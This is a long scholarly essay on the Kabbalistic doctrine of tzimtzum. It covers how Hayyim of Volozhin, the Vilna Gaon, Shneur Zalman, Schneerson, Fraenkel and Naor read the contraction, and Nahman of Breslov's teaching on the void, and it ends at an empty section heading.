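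If Kook is right, our side is like the world of phenomena and God's side is like the thing in itself. A Yeshivat Har Etzion lecture on Kook's letter on the subject applies this comparison to Malkhut. Shneur Zalman had said that Malkhut brings space and time into being, apparently meaning that they are features of reality. On Kook's view, Malkhut produces a consciousness that perceives things in space and time. Hayyim's remarks about the line are closer to Kook's view, since Hayyim explains "higher" and "lower" by what creatures can perceive.

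Ross points out an important limit to the comparison. Kant was unsure what things are like in themselves, whereas the Kabbalists doubted the reality of this world and were certain of God's unity. Kook was not a follower of Kant. He thought the idea of a graspable infinite was a contradiction, and said it could only have come from someone like Kant, a descendant of idolaters. The complaint is odd, because Kant set strict limits on what people can know.

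The difference matters for the filthy alley because Hayyim tells the student that the alley is really full of God, which Kant would not have claimed to know. Hayyim then has to explain why the student should not act on it.

Eliyahu Dessler, a twentieth-century teacher in the Musar movement, which trained people in ethical self-discipline, tried to place God's side further beyond human understanding. He wanted people to know that the two camps agreed on essentials. In a passage that Ross quotes, he says that nobody can grasp from within creation that there is none but God, because this would mean that creation doesn't exist. He says that creation is real only relative to itself. Our concepts are created too, so he concludes that creatures have "only relative truth", each according to his station and condition.

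This gives Hayyim's prohibition a better basis than danger alone. A person who tries to think from God's side has to use concepts from ours. But Dessler's own statement that creation is real only relative to itself also relies on created concepts. If the statement is only relatively true, he can't use it to show how things are beyond creation, and if it is true without qualification, creatures have at least one truth that is not relative. Ross's second level may help, since she describes it as what creatures imagine God's view to be. God's side would then be our best attempt to describe what we can't see, a more modest claim than Hayyim's "definitely true".

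### Can both descriptions be true?

When two people face each other across a table, one can correctly say that the lamp is on the left and the other that it is on the right, because "left" and "right" describe the lamp's position relative to the speaker. Much of what Hayyim says is relative in the same way. God can be hidden from us in an alley without being hidden from himself, and a world can be lower in the order of what we perceive without being further from God.

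Existence is more difficult, because whether there is an alley doesn't seem to depend on point of view. Hayyim says that there are certainly different places from our side, but that from God's side they count as though they did not exist, now as before creation. If both statements are about whether the alley exists, at most one can be true.

Abraham therefore asks why people shouldn't live by God's side if it is the true one. Hayyim can answer that nobody is on God's side, and that even Moses was not allowed to see from there. This answer would not apply to a saint who reached God's side, but Hayyim would deny that such a saint exists. Abraham also asks who "we" are if, from God's side, there is nobody but God. This is harder to answer, because the lamp can be on one person's left and another's right only if there are two people.

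According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, the world on our side is "real and not illusory", and the two sides contradict each other in a paradox. Hayyim would probably welcome the first point, but calling the contradiction a paradox doesn't explain how both sides could be true. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Unity of Opposites Letter 44 Sections F-H (continued)* explains Kook's idea, which goes further, that God's unity had nothing to unite before opposites existed, so it is fully expressed only once contraction has let separate things appear. That would make our side part of the truth. But Hayyim can't easily accept this, because full expression would be something new for God's unity, and he insists that creation brought nothing new from God's side.

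His example of the jar suggests a better solution. There he says that the worlds are nothing *in themselves* and exist because God wills them at every moment. God's side could then describe the world apart from that will, as nothing, and our side could describe the world as it exists through that will, with its alleys and synagogues. These descriptions are compatible, and neither makes the law depend on a mistake.

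Hayyim doesn't always keep to this. At the end of the same chapter, he writes that one could even say there is no creature or world here at all, only God's simple unity. If he meant that strictly, the description from God's side is the true one and ours is only how things look. The rest of the third gate fits the milder view better, because he says there that God wanted worlds to exist and made a law for the people in them.

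## What the Vilna Gaon held, and whether the camps disagreed

Hayyim of Volozhin denied that God had withdrawn from the world. According to Chabad tradition, his teacher, the Vilna Gaon, believed that God had, so Hayyim sided with the Hasidim against his own teacher on a central question of Kabbalah. Yosef Zussman, a rabbi in Jerusalem, thought it absurd that Hayyim, who adored the Gaon, could have disagreed with him about something so basic. He wrote to Schneerson several times to say so, and Naor reports that Schneerson never replied.

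Hayyim's devotion to the Gaon is some evidence that the two agreed about contraction, but they disagreed about the Hasidim. Immanuel Etkes (1998), in *The Gaon of Vilna*, describes the Gaon's campaign as a war to wipe out a deviant sect, whereas Hayyim thought the Hasidim had pure motives and were not heretics. He could therefore have disagreed with the Gaon about contraction too.

The Gaon wrote too little about tzimtzum to make his view clear. According to Fraenkel, he never used the phrase *tzimtzum ki-peshuto* in his writings. Most claims about his view depend on reports from his opponents or on texts that appeared after his death.

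### Every tree and every stone

In 1772, at the time of the first bans, the Gaon, Elijah ben Solomon, complained mainly about conduct. In *Epistle against the Hasidim*, written that year, he accused the Hasidim of telling people not to waste their lives on Torah study, waiting two hours before praying, until the proper time had passed, and turning somersaults in front of the ark. He also wrote that they refused to grieve over their sins because they thought sadness destroyed the unity of God, but none of these charges concerns where God is.

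He made a charge of that kind about twenty-five years later, in a public letter that Yeshivat Har Etzion quotes. He condemned a generation for speaking against the Most High by saying, "This is your God, Israel, in every tree and every stone". The words recall what the Israelites said in front of the golden calf. He added that these people perverted two biblical verses, one blessing God's glory "from His place" and one about God giving life to everything.

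The Gaon probably had in mind *Tzava'at ha-Rivash*, the collection of the Baal Shem Tov's teachings that the Gaon's supporters burned in Vilna. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Vilna Gaon in the Eyes of the Chassidim* quotes a passage from the collection teaching that everything in the universe contains holy sparks, "even wood and stones", and that even a sin does. So he was attacking a real Hasidic teaching, although no Hasid would have called a stone his god.

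Histories date the letter to 1796 or 1797. Its Hebrew year, 5557, fits both, since it ran from autumn 1796 to autumn 1797. Chassidisher Derher's *Reality* (2020) dates the letter to 5657, a century too late, and the burning of the book to Passover 5566, more than eight years after the Gaon's death. These must be misprints for 5557 and 5556, which would put the burning in spring 1796 and the letter in the following Hebrew year. The Gaon wrote the letter within about a year of his death in October 1797.

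Yeshivat Har Etzion infers that the Vilna Gaon was protesting against the idea that God gives life to things by being present in them, and not only by his will and providence. This is plausible, because a quarrel over the verse about giving life would make little sense otherwise. But in the lines the yeshiva quotes, the Gaon does not mention contraction or explain how to understand the two verses.

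The letter establishes that the Gaon considered the way Hasidim talked about God's presence close to idolatry, but it cannot settle whether he thought God's essence was absent from trees and stones. Hayyim believed that God fills every place equally, yet it dismayed him that boys and fools went around repeating that everything is divinity. The Gaon could likewise have held that belief and condemned the slogan.

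### The letter to the Hasidim of Vilna

A letter in Shneur Zalman's name is much more specific about what the Gaon believed. In 1797 Shneur Zalman's followers in Vilna, who were suffering badly in the dispute, asked him to calm it. The writer replies that he can do nothing. He says that he and Menachem Mendel of Vitebsk had already tried to meet the Gaon and explain themselves, but the Gaon refused to see them and left the city to escape the pressure.

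The writer then reports what people in his region have heard from the Gaon's disciples. The Gaon supposedly thought it "outright heresy" to say that God is really found in low, earthly things, and took the Bible's statement that God's glory fills the whole earth to refer to God's providence. Ricchi had interpreted such sayings the same way, for much the same reason.

This report is second-hand evidence at best of what the Gaon held. It comes from an opponent whom he refused to meet, and who relied on what others had heard from the Gaon's disciples. It also concerns God's presence, not contraction itself. Someone who takes "no place is empty of God" to refer to providence has a reason to favour the literal reading of Luria, but need not accept it.

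In the same letter, the writer claims that the Gaon believed the prophet Elijah had revealed only a small part of Luria's teaching. The Gaon reportedly considered the rest Luria's own wisdom, which nobody had to accept, and thought the written versions were full of errors. If so, he may have denied that God is present in stones without interpreting Luria at all, because he thought Luria, or Luria's students, had no authority on the point.

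Fraenkel says that a famous letter about the Gaon's view of contraction is a forgery. It first appeared in 1858, in an appendix to *Metzaref ha-Avodah*, and is now letter 34 in the Chabad edition of Shneur Zalman's correspondence. Yeshivat Har Etzion cites the letter as number 56 in another collection, so a reader could easily miss the connection.

The two letters are almost certainly the same. Lamm Legacy's *The Metzaref Avodah* (1968), an essay by the American rabbi Norman Lamm, describes the appendix to the 1858 book as a letter from Shneur Zalman to his followers in Vilna that answers the charges of the Mitnagdim and recounts his attempts at reconciliation. Its recipients and subject match those of Yeshivat Har Etzion's letter, and the charge that the Gaon was not fully loyal to Luria appears in both that letter and Lamm's discussion.

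The book is certainly a fabrication. It purports to be an exchange of letters from 1786 between a Hasid and a Mitnaged, but the correspondents mention the academy at Volozhin, which opened in 1802, and *Nefesh ha-Hayyim*, which appeared in 1824. The Hasid also claims to have left the academy to follow a master who had died in 1787. Lamm thinks the author was probably Jacob Bachrach, a scholar born in 1824, whose name forms an acrostic at the end of the introduction.

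So the letter became public about sixty years after its supposed date, attached to a fabricated correspondence. Fraenkel's book also presents what he says is hard evidence against the letter. Naor rejects most of Fraenkel's conclusions but agrees that the letter is a forgery.

Lamm nevertheless treated the letter as Shneur Zalman's, although he knew the rest of the book was unreliable. His view is defensible, since someone passing off invented letters might well include a real one to make the others more convincing. Yeshivat Har Etzion also treats the letter as genuine.

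Lamm's account may support this. He says that Shneur Zalman questioned the Gaon's loyalty to Luria in a letter, and that Hayyim answered the charge in 1820, in his introduction to one of the Gaon's commentaries. If Hayyim was answering this letter, it existed before Bachrach was born.

But the author of the 1858 book knew Hayyim's introduction and referred to it. He could have found there a charge that Hayyim denied, and then composed a letter in which Shneur Zalman made it. Hayyim could also have been responding to a rumour, so Lamm's point would be strong only if Hayyim identified the letter he was answering.

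The letter's authenticity is therefore doubtful. Even if it is genuine, it shows only what Hasidim in White Russia had heard about the Gaon, so it is weak evidence of what he thought about contraction.

Another of Shneur Zalman's letters, number 25 in the *Tanya*'s collection, does not depend on the 1858 book. In it he defends the teaching that the divine presence can rest in the mouth of someone who interrupts a prayer. A Chassidisher Derher recounts that he appeals to the verse "Do I not fill the heavens and the earth?" and to the simple faith of earlier generations, who did not use human reason to investigate God. The letter shows that opponents objected to the idea that God is present in lowly things, but not how the Gaon understood contraction.

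### The passage missing from the *Tanya* until 1900

In the *Tanya*, Shneur Zalman of Liady attacks unnamed literalists as "wise men in their own eyes" who think that God withdrew himself and his essence from the world and only supervises it from above. He asks God to forgive them and, in one translation, adds that they "do not speak wisely".

No printed edition of the *Tanya* included the passage for over a century. Shneur Zalman's heirs kept it in manuscript until 1900, when Shalom DovBer, the fifth leader of Chabad, had the Romm press in Vilna print it.

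An obvious explanation, which Naor favours, is that the passage was aimed at the Gaon. Publishing it in the 1790s would have made a dangerous quarrel worse, but by 1900 Hasidim in Vilna no longer faced excommunication over it. Naor also cites a letter by Shlomo Zalman Schneerson (1830–1900), the rebbe of Kopust, who says that the Baal Shem Tov's view of contraction was opposed to those of Ricchi and the Gaon. This shows that the belief about the Gaon was older than Menachem Mendel Schneerson, but the Kopust rebbe was twenty-eight when the disputed letter came out and may have relied on it.

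Fraenkel thinks the passage was aimed at Sabbatians such as Nehemiah Hayon, whom Ergas had attacked. He points out that the *Tanya* quotes Ricchi's *Mishnat Hasidim* twice, and he doubts that such a careful author would quote a man he was also calling "wise in his own eyes", a phrase from Isaiah that rabbinic writers applied to the wicked.

Naor finds the passage much too gentle to be aimed at Sabbatians, since rabbis usually cursed them rather than asking God to forgive them. He quotes a parallel from Aaron Halevi Horowitz of Starosselje, a leading pupil of Shneur Zalman, who defends the literalists by saying they spoke from lack of understanding and not by design. Naor also asks why anyone would have suppressed an attack on Sabbatians, when the Gaon and his followers condemned them too.

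Fraenkel reasonably argues that Shneur Zalman may have left the section out for some reason other than to avoid giving offence. The missing section runs to several pages, and most of its content appears elsewhere in the *Tanya*. If Shneur Zalman had only wanted to avoid offence, he could have removed two or three harsh phrases and kept the rest. But the section's argument, and not just its tone, could have offended readers in Vilna if they thought he was refuting the Gaon.

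Fraenkel's argument from Shneur Zalman's character is weaker. After his release from prison in 1798, Shneur Zalman wrote to his followers about the value of silence during controversy, and Fraenkel thinks it would have been hypocritical of him to mock the Gaon. But the *Tanya* had gone to press before then, so the advice cannot show how he felt when he wrote the passage. He may also have left the passage out because he believed in such restraint.

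Ricchi best fits the passage because of his image of the king at the window. Naor suggests that Shneur Zalman could have valued Ricchi's digest of Luria while rejecting his other book, and a prayer for forgiveness suits a respected scholar who has made a mistake. Since Shneur Zalman writes in the plural, he may have meant the Gaon as well. Abraham Isaac Kook objected to both identifications, and when Hayyim Yitzhak Bunin made them in a 1933 book, Kook wrote to ask him for a retraction.

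As Fraenkel says, even identifying the target would show at most what Shneur Zalman thought the Gaon believed, not what the Gaon himself believed.

### A limit on God's will

The most direct explanation of contraction published under the Gaon's name is in notes at the end of his commentary on *Sifra di-Tzeniuta* ("Book of Concealment"), a short, obscure part of the *Zohar*. The commentary came out in 1820, twenty-three years after his death, with the introduction by Hayyim that Lamm mentions.

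The notes begin from the principle that nobody can think or speak about Ein Sof in himself. Everything Kabbalists say about Ein Sof and the sefirot concerns God's will and providence, which people know from what God does. God's will is as unlimited as God is, but everything in the worlds has a number and a measure. An unrestrained will would not produce such worlds, so God limited his will to create them. Luria called this limit contraction.

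On this account, the vacated space stands for the absence of unlimited willing, and the line that enters it stands for the small measure of providence by which God governs finite things. Nothing moves out of a place, and God's essence plays no part in the process.

This differs from both of the usual readings. The notes describe a real limit on what God does, not just on what creatures can see. But since the limit is on God's will, it does not follow that God's essence has withdrawn. Similarly, a composer who could write for a full orchestra may choose to write a piece for one flute. The composer's abilities are unchanged, but the piece really does have only one part, with no others hidden in it.

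Moses Hayyim Luzzatto (1707–1746), an Italian Kabbalist, had already given a similar account in *Kalah Pithei Hokhmah* ("138 Openings of Wisdom"), published in Koretz in 1785. He also held that Kabbalah describes God's will, not his essence. In his account, God's power is unlimited, and no finite creature could have resulted if God had used all of it. When God wanted to create, he set aside his limitlessness and adopted a limited way of acting, which Luzzatto calls contraction.

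Luzzatto can also explain the residue left in the void. God's unlimited power always included the power to do limited things, but nobody could have told it apart from the rest. Once God set the unlimited power aside, the limited power remained and became noticeable. This resembles ibn Tabul's dust in the sea, except that ibn Tabul was describing something in the divine light, while Luzzatto was describing a way of acting.

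Both accounts are better at explaining why the world is finite than why there is anything besides God. Emden wanted to know where a world could fit if God is everywhere. A limit on God's will answers this only if God's presence never kept other things out, in which case the question was mistaken. Ergas had also rejected the idea that God's will contracted. Luzzatto could reply that choosing to do something limited does not reduce anyone's power, but Ergas doubted that we can speak of a will in Ein Sof at all.

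Naor classes the notes as a non-literal reading, and they do not support Ricchi's claim about God's essence. They are also hard to reconcile with Sedley's report that the Gaon took the contraction literally for God's essence, because if nobody can speak about that essence, nobody can say that it has withdrawn. Sedley also reports that the Gaon denied that God's will had ever left the world. The notes are compatible with this, since a will can be limited and still be at work in the world.

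As a literalist, Elyashiv had an obvious reason to doubt that the notes represented the Gaon's view, but his doubts are not unreasonable, because the notes appeared so late and come after the commentary rather than in it. Hayyim's introduction to the volume suggests that the Gaon's circle accepted its contents, but it does not prove who wrote the notes.

The scholar Mordechai Pachter noticed that Elyashiv's position puts him in strange agreement with the Lubavitch tradition. The two disagreed about contraction, yet both held that the Gaon took it literally. Neither has a secure basis for this reading, since Elyashiv had to set aside the notes and the Lubavitch tradition drew on the disputed letter. Their agreement is therefore not strong evidence, even though they had different reasons for wanting the reading to be true.

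Chabad writers also point to places in the Gaon's other commentaries where he avoids explaining sayings about God's omnipresence as claims about an actual presence. These passages are more useful as evidence because they are unconnected with the quarrel over Hasidism. They fit the notes quite well, since someone who thinks Kabbalah concerns only God's will and providence would naturally explain such sayings through providence. That would not make him a literalist of Ricchi's kind. If the notes are authentic, this reading is probably the best account of the Gaon's position, but their authorship is uncertain.

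### Dessler's proclamation

Eliyahu Dessler, who held that creatures have only relative truth, tried to end the argument just before the Second World War. He was living in London, where he spent much time discussing Kabbalah with Yitzhak Horowitz, a Lubavitch Hasid raising money for the movement. Dessler had read *Nefesh ha-Hayyim* and could not see how its view of contraction differed from the *Tanya*'s.

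He wrote to Yosef Yitzchak Schneersohn, the sixth leader of Chabad, that he had often asked learned Hasidim to explain how Shneur Zalman and the Gaon differed, but that "no-one answers me clearly". He thought unity was needed at the time, so in 1938 he proposed a proclamation that there was no real disagreement and asked Horowitz to sign it.

Dessler was well placed to judge the Hasidic side because, as Fraenkel points out, he had studied with Mordechai Duchman, a pupil of Eizik of Homel, who was a pupil of Shneur Zalman. But he formed his impression of the Gaon's view from *Nefesh ha-Hayyim*, and Hayyim's agreement with Shneur Zalman does not show that the Gaon agreed with them.

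### Schneerson's four positions

Menachem Mendel Schneerson, the rebbe's son-in-law and later his successor, wrote the reply and sent it from Paris in early 1939 to Yerachmiel Benjaminson, a London rabbi acting as an intermediary. It appears in English as the Lubavitcher Rebbe's *An analysis of different approaches regarding tzimtzum, the process of Divine self-limitation*. Schneerson was amazed that anyone who had studied Kabbalah could think all the approaches were essentially the same. He wrote that Luria's own disciples had disagreed radically.

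His two questions, whether God withdrew or only hid, and whether this affected the light alone or also its source, give four positions.

| What contraction was | What it affected | Who held this, according to Schneerson |
|---|---|---|
| A literal withdrawal | God's essence | The Mitnagdim of Shneur Zalman's time |
| A literal withdrawal | Only God's light | Nobody named |
| A concealment | The source of the light as well | Hayyim of Volozhin |
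| A concealment | Only God's light, and only its lowest level | Chabad |

Schneerson says that Hayyim differed from the Gaon. He does not attribute any of the positions to the Gaon by name, but since the Gaon led the Mitnagdim, Schneerson evidently counts him among those who thought God's essence had withdrawn. He also suspects that Hayyim had read the *Tanya* and been influenced by it, though he admits that he has no definite proof.

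The table is clearer than the usual division into literal and figurative readings, because it separates what happened from what it happened to. Ibn Tabul could belong in the position with no name beside it, since he described a real withdrawal but thought nobody could speak of the Creator's essence. The notes under the Gaon's name might belong there too, since they describe a real limit, and if all talk of God's light is really about God's will, then the limit affected the light and not its source.

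Schneerson's evidence for placing the Mitnagdim elsewhere is not strong. He attributes to them Ricchi's argument that a king cannot be in a place of filth. He cites the *Tanya* passage first printed in 1900, the end of letter 25, and the proclamations against the Hasidim, whose authors appealed to the laws about filthy places. He also recalls that *Beit Rebbi*, a history of Chabad, includes a relevant letter by Shneur Zalman. His editors identify it as letter 34, which Fraenkel and Naor consider a forgery. Of these sources, only this letter reports the Gaon's own view.

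The rest of his evidence suggests that some Mitnagdim objected to the idea that God is present in low places, but it does not show that all of them, or the Gaon, shared Ricchi's view of God's essence. Schneerson's letter is therefore more reliable as a classification of possible views than as a history of who held them.

Dessler's proclamation never appeared. An early edition of his collected writings included part of his own letter, but the editor later removed it to make room for another paragraph. Fraenkel says the complete text is in a book by Dessler's son-in-law.

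Schneerson later became more sympathetic to the literal reading. A Chassidisher Derher recounts a conversation at a festival meal in 1970, when his brother-in-law referred to the literalists as "those who were mistaken". Schneerson was reluctant to apply this phrase to great rabbis such as Ricchi, and said their opinion made sense to him. He argued that logic did not yet apply before the contraction, so God could have limited himself without becoming deficient. In his view, Shneur Zalman objected to Ricchi's attempt to make the withdrawal logical by comparing God to a king looking out of a window. Schneerson held that Shneur Zalman knew from the Baal Shem Tov's teaching that the contraction was not literal, and would not have rejected the other opinion on logical grounds alone.

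This is generous to Ricchi, who admitted he did not understand how God could withdraw. But if logic does not apply before the contraction, Ergas's objections about change and limit also fail, and the dispute between the readings depends on which tradition one trusts.

### Fraenkel's thesis and Naor's objection

Fraenkel took up Dessler's project in *Nefesh HaTzimtzum*, his two-volume 2015 study. He argues that the Gaon, Hayyim, Elyashiv and Shneur Zalman all understood contraction in the same way, and that differences in their vocabulary have misled nearly everyone.

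Fraenkel's case depends on Malkhut, which every level of reality has in Luria's system. He says the Malkhut of a level is in a different dimension from the level itself, so a change in Malkhut leaves the level as it was. He takes Ein Sof to be the first level that emanated from God's essence. On his account, the first contraction happened in the Malkhut of Ein Sof and therefore changed neither Ein Sof nor the essence.

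God is therefore absent within Malkhut and fully present above it. Writers who emphasize the absence describe things from below, while those who emphasize the presence describe them from above, as in Hayyim's distinction between God's side and ours. Fraenkel also finds both descriptions in the *Tanya*'s letters, where Shneur Zalman says that from God's point of view a creature is as nothing, but from its own it is an entirely separate thing.

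Elyashiv's statement about Malkhut fits the *Tanya*, where Shneur Zalman identifies God's Malkhut with contraction and concealment. Even Schneerson, who wanted to keep the positions distinct, said that the contraction affected only the lowest level of the light. This is good evidence that the camps agreed about where the contraction took place.

But confining tzimtzum to Malkhut still leaves open whether anything really left Malkhut or was only concealed there. Either way, the levels above Malkhut would be unaffected, but only a real departure would leave an empty space.

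The quotations also don't fully support Fraenkel's claim that Malkhut is in another dimension. If Malkhut is part of Ein Sof, a change in Malkhut would seem to be a change in Ein Sof, and Ergas's objection applies again. In the essay summarizing his thesis, Fraenkel quotes Shneur Zalman and Elyashiv on this point but not the Gaon himself, leaving that evidence to his book.

In his review, Naor ignores Malkhut and objects mainly that Fraenkel overuses the distinction between the human and divine points of view. The distinction is real, and Naor lists Luzzatto, Ricchi and others who drew it. But he thinks it too simple to assume that every literalist except the Sabbatians was describing the human point of view and every figurative reader the divine one. His main counterexample is Ricchi's disputed sentence. Naor concludes that Hasidim and Mitnagdim may have to make peace while continuing to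 disagree.

Ricchi's view alone shows that not all Kabbalists agreed. It is harder to say whether the Gaon agreed with Shneur Zalman, because the evidence for the Gaon's view is so poor. There is good evidence that Hayyim agreed with Shneur Zalman, except on Schneerson's question of whether the concealment reached the source of the light.

A Chassidisher Derher suggests a way to test whether the camps really disagreed. A foot cannot think, so we say that ideas are absent from it, not that it has ideas and is unaware of them. According to the article, literalists thought of God's infinite light in the same way, as absent from finite worlds because they cannot register it. Shneur Zalman held that God is unlike an idea and can be fully present where nothing registers him. If this is a fair account of the literalists, the dispute was over whether something can be present in a place it does not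 noticeably affect, and they were not imagining a body that moves aside. Hayyim gave the same answer as Shneur Zalman. The Gaon's surviving statements do not show which answer he would have given.

The two camps also disagreed about how widely to share the idea that God is everywhere. Eizik of Homel wrote that all Hasidim have the faith that "All is God", and that Mitnagdim have it only in a very concealed way, like the Israelites in Egypt. The *Tanya* and *Nefesh ha-Hayyim* use "filling" and "surrounding" in opposite ways, which Shelomo Fisher, a rabbi in Jerusalem, thought was only a difference in wording. According to Naor, others see a substantial difference behind the wording, since Hasidim treat God's presence as a common experience and Mitnagdim treat it as a mystery for a few.

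Shuchat (2018) notes that Hayyim admitted Hasidic students to his academy but continued to argue against Hasidic ideology. Lamm describes some of these arguments. Hayyim held that studying Torah protects a person from sin even if he does it for the wrong reasons, and he did not think anyone could concentrate on a legal text while consciously communing with God. The Hasid in the 1858 book replies that study loses its spiritual force without prayer, and that devotion can continue below the surface while the mind is busy with the law. Neither position requires believing that God had withdrawn from the world.

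## Nahman of Breslov: a void that must be both empty and full

Nahman of Breslov (1772–1810) refused to choose between the literal and figurative readings of the contraction. The usual history of the quarrel would place him on the figurative side, because he was a Hasidic master and a great-grandson of the Baal Shem Tov. But in lesson 64 of the first part of *Likkutei Moharan*, the main collection of his teachings, he says that the void has no God in it and also that God is certainly there.

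### The argument

The lesson begins by explaining that God created the world because he wanted to show compassion, and without a world there was nobody to show it to. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *"Tzimtzum" in the Teachings of Rav Nachman* contrasts this with Tishby's account of Luria, in which Ein Sof has to rid itself of judgment and the world is almost a side effect. For Nahman, God contracts freely and for the sake of creatures.

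The contraction leads to a contradiction. In the translation in Sefaria's *Shever*, Nahman says that we have to assert both "existence and nonexistence" of the void. His reasoning comes to this:

1. Before creation there was nothing but Ein Sof.
2. A world cannot exist in a place that Ein Sof fills.
3. There is a world, so there must be a place without God in it.
4. Nothing can exist without God's life-force.
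5. The void exists, so God's life-force is in it.
6. Wherever God's life-force is, God is, so the void has God in it.

The third and sixth steps contradict each other, since God is absent from the void according to one and present in it according to the other.

Both halves of the argument had been made before. Emden had argued that God must empty a place for the world, and Shneur Zalman had argued that a creature would vanish if God's power left it. But each of the earlier readers avoided the contradiction by rejecting one of the premises, while Nahman accepts them all. Ricchi thought God could sustain the world from outside, so he would reject the fifth step. Shneur Zalman and Hayyim of Volozhin did not think that God's presence keeps a world out, so they would reject the second.

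Nahman could also have avoided the contradiction by saying that only God's light left the void and the essence stayed. He first says that God contracted the light, but a few sentences later he says that God withdrew his *Elohut*, "Godliness", and he uses the same word for what remains there. The contradiction depends on the word meaning the same thing both times, which he assumes without argument.

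Nahman says that God is absent from the void "so to speak", but calls God's presence there "the actual truth". Although this wording could suggest that God only seems to be absent, an apparent absence would not be enough for Nahman's argument that the void must be empty. He says that if God had not withdrawn, the place would not be vacant and there would be no room for a world.

Nahman concludes that nobody can understand the void until "the Future", the age to come. He says that we have to assert two contradictory things about it, but he stops short of saying that a contradiction is true. His position leaves open that someone who understood the void would see how the two fit together.

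### A void that stays

In most accounts the void is a stage in creation, and light soon enters it. Magid (1995) writes in *Through the Void* that, as far as he knows, only Nahman thought the void remains after creation. In Nahman's picture, God fills the worlds, the void surrounds them, and God surrounds the void. Without the void to separate the God who fills from the God who surrounds, everything would be one again.

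Vital set a partial precedent by leaving a small gap between the end of the line and the surrounding light for the same reason. Nahman extends the gap around the whole world and does not mention a residue in it.

This picture moves the contradiction from the creatures in the worlds to the space around the worlds. God could be inside the creatures and absent only from that space, but Nahman says that the void itself comes from God's wisdom, so it too cannot exist without God.

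For Nahman, the void is permanent, so contraction is still going on, in people as well as in the world. Yeshivat Har Etzion compares him with Joseph B. Soloveitchik, a twentieth-century American rabbi who thought people should imitate God's withdrawal by sometimes stepping back themselves. Nahman teaches elsewhere that a Jew's longing for God is infinite and has to contract before he can serve God in a measured way. He also said that some great scholars know too much to produce a new idea, and that they should act as if they know nothing.

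### Questions without answers

Nahman then distinguishes two kinds of heresy. The first comes from secular learning, which he traces to the broken vessels and compares to bodily waste such as nails, hair and sweat. Holy sparks and letters fell into it when the vessels broke, so a person drawn into this heresy can find both God and an answer there.

The other kind comes from the void and has no answer. Nahman quotes a verse from Proverbs, "None that go to her return", and plays on the Hebrew word *teshuvah*, which means both "return" and "answer". Answering such a question would mean finding God in the void. But if anyone could find God there, the void would not be empty and the world could not exist. So people can exist only if there are some questions they cannot answer.

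This changes the argument. Earlier, God had to be absent to make room for the world, but now it seems enough that nobody can find him. If so, God could be present everywhere but hidden, which is close to what Chabad taught, and there would be no contradiction. If hiding is not enough, Nahman still has to explain how God can really be in the void and still leave room for the world.

Nahman also says that these questions are not real wisdom. He compares them to a false argument about a passage of Talmud that seems brilliant only because nobody present is learned enough to refute it. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The 'Empty Space' (Part 1)* asks whether they are good questions without answers or not questions at all, and traces the ambiguity to the void. God is in fact present in the void, so the questions rest on a mistake, but we cannot see the mistake because we cannot help thinking of the void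 as empty. This fits Nahman's statement that an answer certainly exists. It also means he does not think the doubter has discovered that God is absent.

The only such question he quotes is about suffering. In a Talmudic story, Moses sees how Rabbi Akiva will die and asks, "Is this the Torah, and is this its reward?" God replies, "Be silent! Thus has it arisen in thought." Nahman explains that God made the world by speech, and speech gives each thing its limits. The void contains no speech, or even wordless thought, so there is nothing from which to construct an answer.

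Nahman tells people to meet these questions with faith and silence. They should believe that God surrounds even the void, and should not study the questions at all. He connects *Ivrim*, "Hebrews", with *ovrim*, "those who pass over", because Jews pass over the void by faith. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The 'Empty Space' (2)* points out that he usually gives the opposite advice, telling people in doubt to look for God where they are.

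The same series of lectures first compares a person in the void to a woman whose husband has been killed, rather than one whose husband is a captive and may come back. Later it compares the person to a woman whose husband sometimes leaves the house. This version is more hopeful, but it depends on the belief that God is still somewhere beyond the void, which a person in this kind of doubt may no longer hold.

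Nahman makes one exception to the ban on studying these questions. A great *tzaddik*, or holy man, who resembles Moses must study them to rescue the souls that have sunk into them. Moses was "heavy of speech", which Nahman takes to mean that Moses had reached a silence above speech.

It is less clear how silence rescues anyone. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Silence (Part IV)* offers two explanations. The tzaddik may set an example by showing that he does not understand either and still believes. Or his silence may bring the doubter into contact with the God who surrounds the void. The end of the lesson, translated in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Niggun (V)*, favours the second. Nahman says there that every branch of knowledge, even heresy, has its own melody, and that the tzaddik knows the highest one, which belongs to faith in the infinite light. This melody raises the fallen souls. It makes sense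 that he would turn to music if no argument can reach them.

Nahman may have had himself in mind. Late in life he moved to Uman, a Ukrainian town known for its Jewish heretics, and stayed at first with a prominent supporter of the Jewish Enlightenment. Magid reports the traditional explanation that he wanted to redeem the divine sparks in these people's souls.

The Israeli rabbi Menachem Froman, whom Sefaria quotes, allows more people into the void than Nahman did. He would admit anyone whose religion rests on silence, but not people whose faith depends on having answers, because their faith would collapse there.

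Nahman does not explain how to tell the two kinds of question apart, so someone who meets a hard but answerable objection could decide that it comes from the void and stop thinking about it too soon. His own example shows the danger, since a better scholar could refute the false argument about the Talmud.

### Scholars who make room by disagreeing

In the fourth part of the lesson, Nahman says that disputes between scholars repeat the creation of the world. If all scholars agreed, there would be no room for a world. When they disagree, each moves to a different side, as the light did, and a void opens between them. They then create a world in this void by speaking, as God did. Nahman finds the same idea in the Mishnah, an early rabbinic law code, where a speaker says he grew up "between the Sages". Nahman explains that there is a space between the Sages only because they differ.

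Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Disputes V* stresses that the words of the dispute itself, rather than the words that settle it, create the world. The lecture also quotes Nahman's remark that people who oppose someone give him room to grow, just as solid ground must part a little for a seed to grow. In another lesson, Nahman traces trade to disagreement, because a sale requires one person who wants to sell and another who wants to buy. He expects trade to end when there is universal peace.

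Nahman holds that the scholars should say only as much as the creation of the world requires. Too much talk, he warns, produces shells of evil, just as too much light did when the vessels broke.

This seems to conflict with his advice to be silent in the void. Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests that in the earlier parts of the lesson a person faces a void that God has made, whereas the disputing scholars join God in making one. That is plausible, though Nahman also says in the part about the scholars that nothing is better in the void than silence. Perhaps he means that scholars need silence to enter the void and speech to build in it.

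The comparison also suggests a better reason why Ein Sof leaves no room for a world. When scholars all agree, nothing distinguishes one view from another. If Ein Sof leaves no room in this sense, it is because it contains no differences, not because it takes up too much space. Emden's picture of God as something like air in a vessel would then be misleading.

But the comparison does not help with the contradiction. Two scholars can leave a gap between them because each is limited and can take one side of a question, and neither has to be in the gap too. Ein Sof has no limits, and Nahman insists that God is in the void as well as around it.

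### Felt absence or hidden presence

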